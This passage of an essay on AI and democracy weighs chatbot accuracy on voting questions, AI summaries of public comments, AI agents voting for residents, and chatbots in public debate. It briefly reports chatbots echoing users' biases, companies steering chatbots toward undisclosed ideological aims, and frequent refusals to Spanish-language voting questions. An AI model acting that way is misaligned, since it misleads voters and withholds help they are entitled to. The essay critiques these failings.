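Errors have probably become less common. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which experts rated about half of the answers from leading models as inaccurate. One answer was that Californians could vote by text message. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9 per cent of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The two tests used different questions and methods, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. But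 CyberScoop also reports that AI has become better at basic election facts, though not reliable enough to be a voter's main source.

Minority views are a harder case because developers may be measuring the wrong thing. Lazar and Manuali note that a common way to score summaries is to count the words they share with a reference text. If the reference reads "Residents do not want the stop to close" and a model's summary leaves out "not", seven of the eight words still match, so the summary scores high even though it reports the opposite of what residents said. A better model will help only if somebody tests whether its summaries keep the meaning and the rare objections.

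Better prediction also has a limit, because people's opinions can change when they talk to each other.

Accuracy makes little difference when officials ignore what they read:

chance that an objection changes the plan = chance that the tool reports it × chance that officials act on it

Suppose a tool shows officials 75 per cent of sound objections, and they act on 4 per cent of the ones they see. A sound objection then has a 3 per cent chance of changing the plan, and a perfect tool would raise that only to 4 per cent. If a new rule led officials to act on 20 per cent of the objections they saw, the chance would be 15 per cent with the same tool.

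An accurate model can still serve its owner's interests, because the owner can choose which true facts a voter sees first. The New Republic reports that in 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. Outsiders try to influence chatbots too, and some American political operatives told NOTUS that their early efforts had had some success.

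The charge of techno-solutionism fits the last four objections in the table. A critic who relies only on a model's errors may have to withdraw the charge if the next model corrects them. But an advocate who promises a more accurate model has not answered a critic who asks why officials would listen.

### Five questions to ask about a proposal

Anyone can ask these questions about a proposed tool. The answers for Brazil's voting machines show what a good case looks like:

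1. What causes the problem? Many people could not fill in the paper ballot.
2. Who must act on the output? Election officials had to count the votes and allocate seats.
3. Who can contest it? Voters could correct a mistake before confirming their choice. But they got no paper record of their vote to check, and President Bolsonaro later exploited this in unfounded claims of fraud.
4. What did anyone compare it with? Fujiwara compared the machines with paper ballots in similar places at the same election.
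5. What happens if somebody withdraws it? Brazil could return to paper, at the cost of millions of uncounted votes.

Now suppose the bus council wants an AI summary of its 20,000 comments. The charge of solutionism would be unfair if a rule made councillors reply to the summary. The summary addresses the cause if the council ignored earlier consultations because nobody had time to read them, but not if councillors read the last report and ignored it. Without the rule, they are free to ignore this one too. Residents can contest the summary if the council publishes the comments and shows people a draft. The software should be compared with a clerk who reads a sample of 500, because the council would go back to that method if it stopped using the software. It would lose little by going back, so it can safely experiment.

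Suppose instead that the council wants digital representatives to vote on the bus map in place of residents. This does better than the summary on the second question, because the result would take effect whether or not councillors liked it. It might also address the cause if people don't vote because they lack time, though not if they think voting is pointless. To be fair, the proposal should be compared with a real local election in which most people stay at home. Lazar and Manuali think an experiment with such agents would be worth running.

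Voting through AI agents does worse on the other questions. A resident may never discover that her agent voted against her wishes. If the council withdrew the agents after ten years, residents would have to start voting again on issues they had stopped following. Designers could ask residents again later in case their views had changed, but Lazar and Manuali's deeper objection is that residents would not persuade one another if only the agents met.

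The agents might also lose an advantage of large numbers. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge a factual question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose the question is whether the new buses will fit under a railway bridge, and each resident has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority view among three residents will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 residents about 98 per cent. But if all the agents run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority view among 101 agents is no more reliable than the view of one. Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would think as differently from one another as the people they represent.

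The charge of solutionism would be fair if the council replaced the vote with AI agents, but much weaker if each agent only advised a resident, who then cast her own vote.

### Chatbots and the informal public sphere

Lazar and Manuali propose instead using AI where people inform themselves and argue before any official decision. They suggest LLMs could moderate online discussion, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, and challenge conspiracy theories with arguments tailored to the believer. LLMs could also explain government services to people who struggle with the national language. Lazar and Manuali admit that LLMs have so far mostly filled the web with junk text and cannot yet be trusted in these roles. But they think developers could train and test the models for them, and would very likely overcome these limitations by working with political theorists.

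Many voters already use AI to research their ballots. The New Republic describes a man in Baltimore who spent about 20 hours researching a previous ballot but needed only one hour with Claude's help. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies AI and persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics endorsed his choices. However, Rand warns that AI tends to reflect a user's biases when it describes the candidates.

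For the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, using questions taken word for word from Google's search suggestions. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, reports that 5.9 per cent of the October answers about how to vote could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If errors were independent, a voter who asked four such questions would have about a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one answer like that. Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

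Other tests from that autumn were no more reassuring. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 per cent. These figures come from different tasks and are weak evidence of how often voters would have been misinformed without AI. A fair comparison would set chatbot users against people who used a search engine, asked a friend or guessed.

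Still, the results support Lazar and Manuali's warning that nobody should trust LLMs in these roles yet. A mistake can do serious harm even outside a formal decision. A voter who is told the wrong deadline may lose her vote, whereas one who gets a bad explanation of a tax proposal can read another before voting. Such errors should be among the easiest to fix, because election offices publish the correct answers and a chatbot could quote or link to them. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot compares two candidates fairly. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports that MIT researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

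The hope that AI will help people who struggle with the national language also looks premature. When the researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32 per cent of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Only 15 per cent of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A better model could close much of this gap, but it could not link to Spanish pages that don't exist.

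Even an accurate chatbot helps only the people who use it. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes that voter guides can increase participation but that people who know little about politics are the least likely to use them. Brazil's voting machines reached people who struggled with the paper ballot because everyone who voted at a polling station had to use one. An election office could come closer to that reach by sending every voter a link to a chatbot that answered only from official pages, in the languages local people speak. It would then need to check whether the people who knew least about the election were using it.
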